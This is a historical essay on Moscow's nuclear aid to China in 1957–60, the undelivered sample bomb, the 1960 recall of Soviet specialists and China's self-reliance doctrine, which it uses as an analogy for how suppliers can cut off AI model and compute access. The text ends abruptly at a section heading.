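# The Soviet withdrawal of nuclear aid to China in 1959–60, the self-reliance doctrine, and offers of AI access

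## The alliance, the bomb programme and the meaning of dependence

In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to help China build an atomic bomb. It sent equipment and specialists, but it never delivered the sample bomb it had promised, and by August 1960 it had withdrawn the last of its nuclear specialists. Chinese leaders concluded that relying on foreign technology gives the supplier a means of control. The Chinese state still presents its bomb as an example of self-reliance, and the memory may shape how Beijing receives foreign offers of artificial intelligence (AI), either trained models or the computing power to run them. The episode raises the question of why a country might refuse technology it wants.

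Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, gave his view of dependence on Soviet aid in July 1958. China had asked Moscow for help in building nuclear-powered submarines, and the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, had responded by raising the idea of a jointly owned fleet. *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958) records Mao withdrawing the request on 22 July. If Moscow attached political conditions, he said, China would refuse such aid "for ten thousand years". But he also told Yudin that China needed Soviet aid and would not send the Soviet specialists home. He recalled telling the Soviet leader that the Chinese would work harder if aid were withheld and would be worse off if they got everything from Moscow.

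A quarrel over a radio station the same year shows more exactly what Mao objected to. Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024), in *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, describe a Soviet proposal to build a long-wave station in China for contact with submarines in the Pacific, with Moscow paying 70 per cent of the 110 million rouble cost. The Chinese military had itself raised the idea. Mao was content for both navies to use the station, but he turned down the subsidy because a share of the ownership came with it. He insisted that China pay for the station and own it, and Moscow gave way.

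### The 1950 alliance and the wish for a bomb

The two countries had been allies since 14 February 1950, a few months after the communists took power in China. The *Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance* (1950), in "The World and Japan" Database, obliged each to help the other "with all the means at its disposal", but only after an attack by Japan or a state allied with Japan. The United States allied with Japan in 1951, so the clause came to cover the enemy that worried Beijing most. The treaty was to run for thirty years and also promised economic help, with respect for sovereignty and no interference in domestic affairs. According to HISTORY.com's *USSR and PRC sign mutual defense treaty* (2009), Moscow added a credit of $300 million and agreed to return a major railway and the ports of Port Arthur and Dairen, which Soviet forces had seized near the end of the Second World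 War. Mao brought up the ports when he lost his temper with Yudin eight years later.

The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history of Soviet nuclear aid based on Chinese and Russian archives, argue that Soviet officials intended the phrase "all the means" to hint at a nuclear umbrella, a promise to protect an ally with one's own nuclear weapons. During Mao's visit to Moscow that winter, the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had shown him a film of the first Soviet atomic test. Shen and Xia write that the film strengthened Mao's resolve to have a Chinese bomb rather than depend on a Soviet one. They cite no document for what Mao concluded, so this looks like an inference from his later actions, though a reasonable one.

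American threats gave him a more pressing reason. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) recounts that President Truman sent nuclear-armed bombers to the Pacific during the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American ones, and that President Eisenhower considered using the bomb to protect Taiwan, where China's defeated Nationalist government had taken refuge. It treats Mao's decision to build a bomb largely as a response to these threats. Moscow already had the bomb, but an ally's bomb protects a country only in disputes over which the ally is willing to risk war, and the two allies had different aims. In July 1954 the Chinese leadership decided that it must take Taiwan, and in September its artillery shelled Jinmen, an island the Nationalists held. Moscow, which was trying to improve relations with the West, worked for a peaceful end to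 the crisis.

Nikita Khrushchev, First Secretary of the Soviet party, visited Beijing in October 1954. He was still fighting for the leadership after Stalin's death in March 1953, and did not also become head of government until March 1958. Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. According to Shen and Xia, the request surprised Khrushchev, who advised Mao to spend the money on the economy because the Soviet Union already protected China. He offered a small research reactor for training and physics, but no help with weapons. The advice was economically sound, and following it would also have preserved the Soviet monopoly on nuclear weapons within the communist bloc, which Moscow was determined to keep.

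Mao accepted the Soviet reactor but still wanted a bomb. On 15 January 1955 he told a meeting of party leaders that China must succeed with Soviet assistance, and that it could also succeed alone if it had the people and resources. The leaders approved a weapons programme. In *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (Mao, 1956), he said that a country that does not want to be bullied has to have the bomb. The rest of the talk is about budgets. He wanted to cut military and administrative spending from 30 per cent of the state budget to about 20 and spend the difference on factories, arguing that China needed a stronger economy to build a bomb.

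Zhou Enlai, the premier, handled much of China's dealings with Moscow and was franker than Mao about the country's weakness. In *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, Zhou (1955) told his ministers, "We are far behind in this area", then added that Soviet help gave him confidence that China could catch up. Marshal Nie Rongzhen was one of three leaders in charge of the nuclear programme. He also directed the missile work from 1956 and led the delegation that negotiated the secret 1957 agreement on new defence technology (the 1957 accord). When Moscow answered a 1956 request for missile aid with little more than teaching materials and fifty student places, Nie told his staff that they would go ahead "with or without the Soviet aid", and kept negotiating.

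### What a bomb programme requires

Most of the work in making a first atomic bomb goes into producing a few kilograms of fissile metal. Miners dig up uranium ore, and a mill extracts the uranium and dries it into a powder called yellowcake. Chemists then convert the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when gently heated. The uranium has to be in a gas for the next step, which sorts its atoms by weight.

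This sorting is called enrichment. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are chemically alike but differ slightly in mass. Less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, according to NEED Project's *Uranium (Nuclear)* (2025), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A bomb needs metal that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. In a gaseous diffusion plant, pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas against porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often because they move slightly faster. The molecules have masses of 349 and 352 units, so the lighter ones are faster by a factor of the square root of 352/349, or 1.0043. One pass through a perfect barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43 per cent. Weapon-grade uranium has a ratio roughly 1,250 times that of natural uranium, so reaching it would take at least 1,700 passes in series through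 perfect barriers, and real barriers require more.

Pumps have to compress the gas again between passes, so the process uses a lot of electricity. The American nuclear regulator's glossary entry, *Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, refers to "enormous amounts of electric power" even for reactor fuel enriched to about 3 per cent. The first such plant in the United States, K-25 in Tennessee, covered two million square feet, according to the K-25 Virtual Museum.

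A bomb can also use plutonium, which can be made without the thousands of barriers. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium, a step known as reprocessing. This route requires a large reactor and a chemical plant whose contents are so radioactive that people must handle them from behind shielding.

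The designers then have to make the metal explode. In the type China first built, ordinary explosives surround a core of enriched uranium and squeeze it from all sides at the same instant. If the timing is off, the core blows apart before much of it has reacted. The last step is a test, which requires a remote site and instruments to measure the result. China carried out its first test on 16 October 1964, at Lop Nur in the western desert.

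In 1955 a country as poor as China could have managed a fair amount of the prospecting alone. Chinese exploration had already made good progress in Liaoning and Guangxi before Soviet geologists arrived, although Zhou worried that drilling crews might fail to recognise uranium ore. The shortage of trained people was worse than the shortage of ore. Zhou reckoned that the work would need at least 300 to 500 specialists, more than China had, and when he asked his minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy, the minister said no. As late as May 1957 the Institute of Physics in Beijing had about 60 nuclear physicists. By comparison, well over 600,000 people worked on the American wartime bomb, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

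Shen and Xia identify enrichment, reprocessing and detonation as the steps that separate a military nuclear programme from a peaceful one. They judge that China had to rely on Soviet aid to complete these steps in five to seven years, as the two superpowers had. A Western embargo left China no other supplier. Enrichment was probably the furthest out of reach, judging by how the Chinese behaved. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, recounts that the delegation that went to Moscow in April 1956 did not at first ask for an enrichment plant, because of the cost and the electricity it would need, and planned to start with plutonium. During the talks, its members recalled reading about a small American plant that cost about $500 million, thought China could afford something similar, and changed their minds. The Soviets were surprised, and two days later offered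 diffusion equipment that one of their plants had just retired.

A financial crisis in 1956 led Beijing to consider whether to keep the plant, send Chinese uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment, or postpone the uranium route. In March 1957 it chose a smaller plant on Chinese soil because, according to Zhang, China wanted a complete fuel cycle and an independent nuclear force. Soviet enrichment would have saved China the cost of a plant, but China would have needed Moscow's consent for every bomb made from that uranium.

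### Leverage, denial and access that a supplier can end

A supplier may hold back technology to gain leverage or to deny it to another party. Leverage is the power to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold something it depends on. Denial is withholding something so that the other party lacks it. The supplier asks for nothing in return, so a country facing denial cannot keep its supplies by giving way, as it could under leverage.

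Until his death, Stalin was willing to protect his allies but not to share the secrets that might let them build their own bombs. When Liu Shaoqi, Mao's second in command, asked to tour Soviet nuclear installations in the summer of 1949, Stalin refused, and the Chinese visitors saw an educational film instead. China offered no concession that would have changed this policy.

On the first evening of the submarine quarrel, Mao asked Yudin whether Moscow would refuse to help if China did not agree to joint management, and so force China to accept. His question described leverage: something China wanted, a demand, and a threat to withhold help. Moscow may not have actually made that threat. Ten days later Khrushchev told Mao in person that nobody in Moscow had had "even an inkling of the idea about a joint fleet", according to the Wilson Center's transcript (1958). Pantsov and Pivovarov could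 not establish what Khrushchev had told Yudin, his ambassador, to say. A recipient with China's history of foreign bases and joint companies may see leverage where the supplier denies intending any, and may still turn the offer down.

A supplier has the most leverage when it provides what this report calls revocable access, meaning access that it can end after the recipient has come to rely on it. Soviet enrichment of Chinese uranium would have been revocable in this sense, except for uranium already enriched and shipped, which Moscow could not easily have recovered.

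The same distinction applies to AI. Model access means using an AI model, either through its owner's servers or by holding a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with suitable machines run it. Compute access means using the chips that train and run models, either by renting them remotely or by buying them. The supplier can cut off remote access at once, but not the use of weights or chips that the customer already holds.

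AI access through a supplier's servers is the easiest kind to cut off. The customer sends requests over the internet and gets answers back, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. The owner can, within minutes, close an account, bar a whole country or swap the model for a weaker one, and a hospital or ministry that has built its work around the service keeps only what it has saved. Rented computing is nearly as easy to stop. The customer loses the capacity and any training run in progress, but keeps the data and weights it has copied elsewhere and can carry on if it finds other chips.

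Bought chips go on working after relations sour, unless the maker has built in a way to disable them remotely. The supplier can still withhold spare parts, software updates, replacements for failed units, and the next, faster generation. The effects build up over years, which gives the owner time to look for substitutes. Copied weights are the hardest to take back. The developer may change the licence or sue, but it cannot delete the file from another country's computers. The holder can study the model, adapt it and run it indefinitely. However, it does not get the successor model, and it still needs chips. If it runs free weights on rented foreign machines, it keeps the model but the supplier can cut off the machines. Proposals for benefit-sharing, which would give other countries a share of AI's gains, often in return for commitments, can use any of these forms.

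## What Moscow promised, delivered and withdrew, 1957–1960

Soviet nuclear aid to China included things Moscow could not take back, such as a working reactor, and people it could call home at a few days' notice. The aid was civilian at first. For almost three years before the 1957 accord, Soviet officials helped China with research, mining and training but kept weapons out of the agreements and teaching material.

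### Civilian aid, 1955–57

Soviet scientists were recommending nuclear aid to China before Mao asked for it. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) quotes a letter of 29 April 1954 from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry. They proposed sending China a small reactor, two particle accelerators, seven tons of heavy water and three or four tons of uranium metal. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant. Kurchatov and Malyshev calculated that China could make at most 5 grams of plutonium a day with this equipment. This would have been a very slow route to a bomb, since it amounts to less than two kilograms a year even if the reactor never stopped.

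The two governments signed a research agreement on 27 April 1955. According to Shen and Xia, Moscow promised to help design and build a heavy-water reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron, a particle accelerator used to study atomic nuclei. It would also supply the fuel and train the staff. Under an agreement signed that January, the two countries would prospect for uranium together, and China could keep what it needed and sell the rest to the Soviet Union. In 1956 Moscow proposed that China take over the prospecting and mining. Beijing agreed, and the Soviet geologists stayed on.

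The reactor and the cyclotron stood at Tuoli, southwest of Beijing. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 13 June 1958, and Soviet officials handed it over on 27 September. Both governments had presented the project as peaceful, but at the handover ceremony Marshal Nie Rongzhen said that the imperialists could "no longer monopolize atomic weapons".

Chinese physicists also trained in the Soviet Union. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, outside Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth, and every member was entitled to the research results. The institute had the largest accelerator of its type in the world. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist, worked there from September 1956 to February 1960 and became a vice-director. He said of his Soviet colleagues, "Whatever we didn't know, they would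 tell us."

In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. They wrote courses, supervised experiments and taught the handling of enriched uranium and plutonium. A former head of the institute told Shen that the number of its nuclear physicists grew from about 60 to 6,000 by the time Vorobyev left in November 1959. The 6,000 can hardly all have been physicists and probably included technicians and other staff, but the growth was clearly very fast.

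Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled in his memoirs that the Chinese repeatedly said their main purpose was to learn how to extract material for a bomb. Moscow declined to respond, but on 17 August 1956 it agreed to help China build an atomic industry. Chinese planners had not decided what to do once they had enriched uranium, and on 12 August 1957 the deputy foreign minister, Zhang Wentian, asked the Soviet embassy to "hold off on the handover of equipment" until the two sides had revised the agreement.

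### The terms of the 1957 accord

By June 1957 the talks had moved on to weapons. That month Nie asked Arkhipov for help with atomic bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov replied that he would need instructions from Moscow. On 22 July he told Nie that the Soviet government was willing to help. Shen and Xia attribute the quick answer to Khrushchev's need for Mao's support after a struggle with his rivals in the Soviet leadership.

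Nie led a delegation of more than forty people to Moscow. In the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, the historian Austin Jersild's introduction to transcripts of the defence-industry meetings notes that officials discussed practical matters such as the quality of Soviet blueprints, the training of technicians and who would pay. Wang Yi, of the Chinese General Staff, told the Soviets that the "best alternative" would be for them simply to provide a guided missile that could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviets did not agree to this, but after almost a week of negotiation they produced a draft that satisfied the Chinese. Mikhail Pervukhin, the Soviet official responsible for foreign economic ties, told Nie that his country had never offered such an agreement before. The two sides signed the agreement on 15 October.

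Under the accord, Moscow was to help China build a complete atomic industry, including research and production for the bomb. It promised a sample atomic bomb (the teaching model) with blueprints, so that Chinese engineers could learn the design. It would sell China equipment for enriching uranium and supply the uranium hexafluoride to start the plant. It would also help design a test site, train people to carry out a test, and deliver sample missiles with their technical papers by the end of 1961. Together with the earlier agreements, these promises covered every stage from processing uranium ore to testing a bomb. During the talks Moscow refused a Chinese request for technical material on nuclear-powered submarines, and that request led to Mao's quarrel with Yudin the following summer.

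Shen and Xia take these terms from Chinese official histories, biographies and memoirs rather than from the signed text. The main promises are not in doubt, because the Soviet side later discussed them in its own letters. The exact wording and whether Moscow attached any conditions are less certain. Sources also disagree about the date. Ichikawa, citing a Russian account, dates a secret Soviet promise of a model bomb to 15 May 1957, but the Chinese records of Nie's request in June and the Soviet replies in July and August make October far more likely.

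A supplementary agreement followed on 29 September 1958, two days after the reactor ceremony. It set out detailed arrangements for individual projects, most importantly completion dates in 1959 or 1960. In all, Moscow had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. It signed this agreement even though Chinese artillery was again shelling Jinmen, an attack that Beijing had begun without consulting Moscow.

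### What arrived

Moscow delivered missiles first. In November 1957 the acting chief Soviet military adviser told the Chinese to expect two trains with 60 wagons of R-2 missiles and equipment. The trains reached the border station of Manzhouli on 20 December. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2, an improved version of the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who headed China's missile academy, told the soldiers: "It is not advanced. But for us, it is a teaching tool." Moscow sent 103 specialists to teach the soldiers how to use it. At first each Soviet soldier trained his Chinese counterpart individually, and after three months the Chinese ran the courses themselves. By late July 1958 China had 1,357 people who could handle the missile.

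The Soviet Union sent gaseous diffusion machines for the enrichment plant, along with an electromagnetic separator, which sorts isotopes by bending their paths in a magnetic field. According to Ichikawa, workers dismantled the separator, with its 250 tons of magnets, at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow and shipped it to China. This information comes from Evgeny Negin, a senior Soviet bomb designer, and his co-author Yuri Smirnov. The official Chinese history of the nuclear industry does not explicitly mention either delivery, but it includes a photograph of an isotope-separation machine that, Ichikawa points out, closely resembles the Soviet diffusion model.

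Counts of the specialists vary widely. In 1958 the main Soviet nuclear administration sent 111 experts, along with 43 geologists to look for ore. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry over the years, whereas a Russian source gives 640 for the whole programme. A Chinese study counts 233, but includes only those who worked on design and construction between July 1955 and the end of 1959. The figures of 640 and more than 1,000 are harder to reconcile, and the higher one rests on what the vice-minister remembered in old age.

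### What the specialists could say

In 1958 Moscow sent designers from Arzamas-16, the secret Soviet centre for nuclear warhead design, to China, where they stayed from 18 June to 2 August. Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, had told specialists bound for China that the Chinese wanted to produce the bomb "and we should tell them how to do it".

Victor Gavrilov lectured on the physics of the bomb, particularly the blast wave and critical mass (the amount of fissile metal needed to sustain a chain reaction). Negin explained the explosive charge and the principles of its construction. Nikolay Maslov drew a diagram of the charge, sketched a bomb casing around it and explained the automatic devices inside. Mao's quarrel with Yudin over the submarines does not seem to have interrupted the lectures. The three men were in China when Mao lost his temper, and they left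 while Khrushchev was in Beijing trying to repair relations.

The lecturers described a bomb that Soviet scientists had designed in 1951, and each was to speak only about the part he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. The specialists later said they had answered everything the Chinese asked, except where Moscow forbade it or they did not know the answer. Negin and Smirnov wrote that the mission had done almost everything, but conceded that some mysteries remained for the Chinese.

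A 1951 design was still worth having. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in 1949, so China would have been starting from a weapon that Soviet scientists knew how to build. Lectures are a poor substitute for blueprints and a sample that engineers can take apart and measure, so the teaching model still mattered after the lectures.

Outside Negin's group, many specialists did not know what they were allowed to say. A 1957 report to the Soviet party's Central Committee described several advisers who had gone to China to teach without being briefed on secrecy. Afraid of punishment, they said nothing or repeated what the Chinese could already read in newspapers. Vorobyev's Chinese colleagues questioned him about the Soviet nuclear submarine programme, whose secrets he had to keep. Yet in the summer of 1958 he lectured in Beijing on nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers a hydrogen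 bomb.

The rules had tightened by the autumn of 1959, when Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev was leaving for China to train missile crews. Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, told him to lecture only on equipment that China already had, and to call Moscow from the embassy if in doubt. Savel'ev called after he and Vorobyev disagreed about whether he could lecture on anything beyond short-range missiles, and Nedelin told him not to answer the Chinese questions.

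Khrushchev later claimed that the Soviet Union had given the Chinese almost everything they asked for and "kept no secrets from them". Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration, citing among other evidence a Chinese study that found Moscow did not transfer the technology of the diffusion plant and its porous barriers. Both this finding and Ichikawa's account of the diffusion machines can be right if Moscow shipped the machines but withheld the knowledge of how to make the barriers. In that case, China could have run the plant but would have struggled to repair or copy it.

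### The model that stayed on the railway

In April 1958 Khrushchev wrote twice to Zhou Enlai about nuclear weapons. On 4 April he announced that the Soviet Union had stopped testing them and asked China to support a general halt. One of his reasons was that other countries might soon have such weapons, which would make an agreement harder. On 24 April he told Zhou which Soviet agency would deliver the teaching model and assured him that it would do so quickly. He gave no sign of seeing a conflict between the two letters. The Western powers had not yet agreed to negotiate, so he did not have to choose between a test ban and nuclear aid to China.

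The Soviet side then asked China to build a special storeroom for the model. When the Chinese had built it, Soviet officials said it was not secure enough. The Chinese tightened security, and Soviet inspectors approved the storeroom. In October 1958, in reply to a Chinese enquiry, Moscow said it would deliver the model and the technical papers, but the promised date passed and neither arrived.

Shen and Xia regard the storeroom demands as pretexts. A government about to send its ally a sample atomic bomb had good reason to worry about how the ally would store it, so the demands alone do not prove bad faith. The silence after the inspectors approved the storeroom is harder to explain as caution about security.

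In 1996 the Russian magazine *Itogi* published an oral history that describes what happened on the Soviet side. According to this account, Soviet staff had loaded the model and its papers into two or three sealed railway wagons about half a year before the final decision. Guards watched the wagons day and night, but no order came to send or unload them. In 1959 Aleksandr Churin, a deputy head of the atomic ministry, telephoned the Central Committee to ask what to do. Khrushchev called a special meeting, which decided not to send the model.

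The story of the wagons rests on recollections from more than thirty-five years later, so the details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, the officials responsible for the delivery were ready to make it, and the leadership delayed it. Khrushchev's son Sergei similarly writes in his biography of his father that, after the Jinmen crisis, Khrushchev and his atomic minister decided they must reconsider the offer of the bomb.

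### The letter of June 1959

Moscow gave its decision in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which an embassy counsellor handed to Zhou six days later. A Chinese delegation was about to leave for Moscow to negotiate. The *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) is about two pages long, and more than half of it concerns a conference in Geneva.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had been negotiating a permanent ban on nuclear tests there. The Central Committee reported that they had agreed on most of the articles. The main difficulty was underground testing, because instruments could not yet reliably detect an explosion below ground. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested a compromise in which each country would accept a fixed number of inspections a year. Moscow had agreed, and President Eisenhower had first refused but was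 now willing to study the idea. A summit meeting was approaching, and the committee told the Chinese that the West would now find it hard to avoid signing.

The committee turned to the bomb only after this. China's minister for the nuclear industry had asked for the sample and the design data. The committee wrote that if Western governments learned Moscow was providing these, they might "seriously wreck" the effort then under way to relax international tension. It therefore proposed that Soviet experts concentrate on helping China build a nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material, as the basis for weapons later.

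The committee argued that this would not slow China's program. Its experts in China estimated that the country needed at least two more years to produce fissile material and would not need the design data until then. But engineers can develop the explosive part of a bomb while others build the enrichment plant, so with the data, China could have done that work during those two years.

During the two years Moscow would find out what the West intended, and the two parties could then decide "how we should jointly act". The committee promised only a decision, though readers have often taken this as a promise to deliver the model two years late. The committee's next paragraph suggests what the decision might be. If the powers signed a permanent test ban in Geneva, the Soviet case against a Chinese bomb would be stronger, because a Chinese test would give Western countries grounds to abandon the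 treaty and blame Moscow.

The committee ended its letter by promising that if war broke out, Soviet nuclear weapons would strike back at any aggressor and defend the whole socialist camp. Khrushchev had given Mao much the same assurance in 1954. The letter contains no threat, no cancellation of the 1957 accord and no open demand on China.

### Did Moscow "tear up" the accord?

The usual Chinese description of the letter is much harsher. On 15 August 1963, during a public quarrel over the new treaty banning most nuclear tests, the Chinese government said that Moscow "unilaterally tore up the agreement on new technology for national defence" on 20 June 1959 and refused to provide a sample bomb and the data for making one. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) reproduces the statement, and variants of the phrase have been common since. The Wilson Center's dossier calls the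 letter a "formal abrogation". Even the archive that holds the text summarises it as a decision that Soviet nuclear assistance must cease, although the Central Committee had offered to continue most of it.

The Chinese statement is right that Moscow withheld the sample and the data without China's consent, but its claim about the accord as a whole was not true in June 1959. In the same period, the Soviet party secretariat approved a plan to send more defence specialists to China, and Khrushchev signed an order for six of them to go that September. They were to stay for one to two years and train Chinese staff in subjects such as multi-stage rockets and missile guidance computers. In October 1959, a Chinese missile crew used Soviet weapons and training to shoot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance plane over Beijing.

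Remarks by Soviet negotiators the following spring are also evidence against a formal cancellation. According to Su Shifang, who worked in the commercial section of the Chinese embassy in Moscow, Soviet delegates at trade talks there in early 1960 hinted that their country ought to provide the teaching model under the agreement, but that "someone", meaning Khrushchev, disagreed. Su told Shen this in an interview more than forty years later, but the negotiators could hardly have spoken that way if they had thought the accord was void.

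In practice, though, most of the nuclear aid ended that winter. Khrushchev and the Chinese leaders quarrelled bitterly in October 1959. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy was reporting that the Soviet side ignored, delayed or declined every request connected with nuclear weapons. Deliveries of equipment and technical material slowed. In March the Soviet party secretariat approved stricter secrecy rules for scientists working abroad, after the KGB received a report on a Soviet academician's visit to Beijing. His hosts had questioned him about secret work and shown him little of their own.

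So Moscow suspended the most important promise in June 1959 and let others lapse over the next year. Chinese officials who had built a storeroom for a bomb that never came may have seen little difference between this and cancelling the accord. But the difference matters for judging Soviet intentions, because a government that continues some of its aid can still restore what it suspended or withdraw what remains.

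### The recall

The final break came in the summer of 1960, when Moscow withdrew its specialists from every branch of the Chinese economy and armed forces. Nuclear specialists began to leave before the two governments exchanged any formal notice. In June Moscow recalled all its experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy and stopped supplying research equipment. On 6 July eight specialists at the nuclear design institute in Beijing were ordered home early. Two days later the five men in charge of installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left China.

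The Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) announced the general recall in a confidential note to the Chinese foreign ministry. The note is about how the Chinese had treated the specialists, and it does not mention the bomb, the 1957 accord or any contract.

Most of the complaints were political. The two parties had been arguing about doctrine, including whether war with the capitalist countries could be avoided, and the embassy accused Chinese officials of trying to turn Soviet citizens against their own party. Officials in Beijing and other cities had made every Soviet expert accept a Russian edition of *Long Live Leninism*, a collection of Chinese articles that Moscow considered heretical. On 19 May the office director of an electrical research institute in Guangzhou had asked the experts there to discuss it. Two Chinese generals had used a meeting with Soviet military specialists to present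 their views on war and peace.

The embassy also complained that the Chinese ignored professional advice and had even burned Soviet experts' technical recommendations. It said it was "difficult not to believe" reports that the Chinese were spying on the experts. It concluded that the experts could no longer do their work under these conditions and would go home "in accordance with their own wishes".

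Some of the specialists may well have wanted to leave, but that cannot explain why Moscow recalled every one of them at once, and the eight at the design institute were obeying an order. The embassy's account of earlier years is more convincing. The embassy said that Moscow had offered to withdraw its experts around the turn of 1957 and again in 1958, after Chinese leaders had criticised some of them, and that Beijing had asked for them to stay both times. This agrees with what Mao told Yudin in July 1958.

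The Wilson Center's archive dates the note to 18 July 1960, but other accounts give 16 July. The Wilson Center's copy, which comes from the East German party archive, is undated. Khrushchev sent the East German party a copy on 18 July with a covering letter in which he referred to the note as already sent. The Wilson Center's date may therefore be the day Moscow informed its allies, and 16 July is at least as plausible.

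The covering letter repeats the grievances in milder language. Khrushchev (1960), in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, told the East Germans that Chinese workers rejected Soviet technical advice as "outdated and conservative" and that the roughly 1,500 Soviet specialists in China could not usefully remain there.

Neither government explained the departures to the public at the time. Time's *The Frigid Friends* described northbound trains from Beijing, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Shenyang filled with Soviet technicians, their families and all their belongings. There were no farewell rallies or press reports. Branko Bogunovic, a Yugoslav correspondent in Beijing, wrote that the official explanation was that their contracts had ended, but that other explanations were circulating in the city.

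By 23 August every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone. They took important blueprints and papers with them, although some quietly left documents for their Chinese colleagues. Nine of the 30 promised nuclear projects were complete that September.

The figures that most histories give for the recall come from an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, of 4 December 1963, more than three years later and during a public exchange of accusations with Moscow. According to the editorial, Moscow withdrew 1,390 experts, tore up 343 contracts and supplementary provisions concerning the experts, and cancelled 257 projects of scientific and technical cooperation. Taiwan Today printed part of the editorial in English, and Spengler (1975), in *Der Abzug der sowjetischen Berater und die Neuorientierung der Wissenschaftspolitik*, quotes the same passage in German.

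The number of experts is credible despite its source, since Khrushchev's own rounded figure was slightly higher. Pantsov and Pivovarov give 2,419 specialists for about 1958, so some two-fifths had already left before the recall. The 343 contracts in the editorial were agreements about the experts themselves, though later accounts often shorten the phrase so that it seems to refer to factories or deliveries. No comparable Soviet figure is available for the contracts or the 257 projects, and the editorial did not separate the nuclear specialists from engineers in steelworks, power stations and universities.

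## The self-reliance doctrine as Chinese leaders wrote it in 1959–1960

By the time the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home in August 1960, Chinese leaders had already decided how to manage without them. They called the policy *zili gengsheng*, or self-reliance, under which China would depend mainly on its own efforts and treat foreign help as a supplement. In 1959 and 1960 they wrote about it mostly for other officials, who had to decide whether to continue asking Moscow for equipment, which specialists to keep, and what to buy elsewhere.

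### Yan'an, and the years when aid was plentiful

The phrase "self-reliance" dates from the war against Japan, when the communists governed a poor rural region around Yan'an, in north-west China. The Nationalist government, nominally their ally, paid a small part of the cost of their armies, then stopped paying and blockaded the region. In December 1942 Mao wrote that the worst period had been 1940 and 1941, when clothing, cooking oil, paper and vegetables were very scarce. The communists had no alternative but to supply themselves, he wrote, although some of their troops had been growing vegetables, raising pigs and making shoes on a trial basis since 1938.

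By January 1945 the region's soldiers and officials needed about 39,000 tonnes of millet a year and grew well over a third of it, taking the rest from the peasants. Mao (1945) gave these figures to a conference of model workers in *We Must Learn to Do Economic Work*. He said units in the rear should supply all their own needs, units at the front about half, and those in guerrilla zones 15 to 25 per cent. He also said, "We hope for foreign aid but cannot be dependent on it." His target for manufactured goods was stricter. The region was to make all its own cotton cloth, iron and paper within two years, a sensible aim for a place under blockade. That August, with Japan close to surrender, Mao repeated that policy should rest on China's own strength, and added, "We are not alone".

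Nie Rongzhen took much the same position in October 1956. He wanted Soviet missiles but vowed to continue missile work whether or not Moscow helped. A report drafted three days later warned that with only the training Moscow had offered, China would need at least seven or eight years before it could start developing and producing missiles. It recommended preparing an independent programme while continuing to negotiate. Shen and Xia recount that the Chinese party then accepted the student places, asked for teachers and sample equipment, and said it still hoped to send a delegation.

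In 1958, when Soviet aid was close to its peak, Mao began to complain that his officials valued it too highly. Mao (1958), in *Talks At The Chengtu Conference*, told party leaders in March that there were two ways to learn from foreigners, by merely imitating them or by learning creatively. He was blunter with senior officers in June. Mao (1958), in *Speech At The Group Leaders' Forum Of The Enlarged Meeting*, objected to a party resolution that had put too much weight on Soviet help. He said that winning that help was "very necessary" but that self-reliance mattered most, and he asked whom the Soviet Union had depended on. Some Soviet advisers had been displeased that the Chinese army didn't copy their regulations, and Mao suggested asking them whether they copied Chinese ones. He also warned the officers against eating "pre-cooked food".

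Mao gave this speech on 28 June 1958, while Soviet bomb designers were lecturing in China and a year before Moscow withheld the teaching model. A week earlier he had told the same meeting that China could make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles with ten years' effort. Mao already ranked China's own efforts above foreign aid when he had good reason to expect the aid to continue, so the doctrine was not a reaction to the break. He ranked them this way partly because he thought officers who copied Soviet manuals were not thinking for themselves.

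### Eight years

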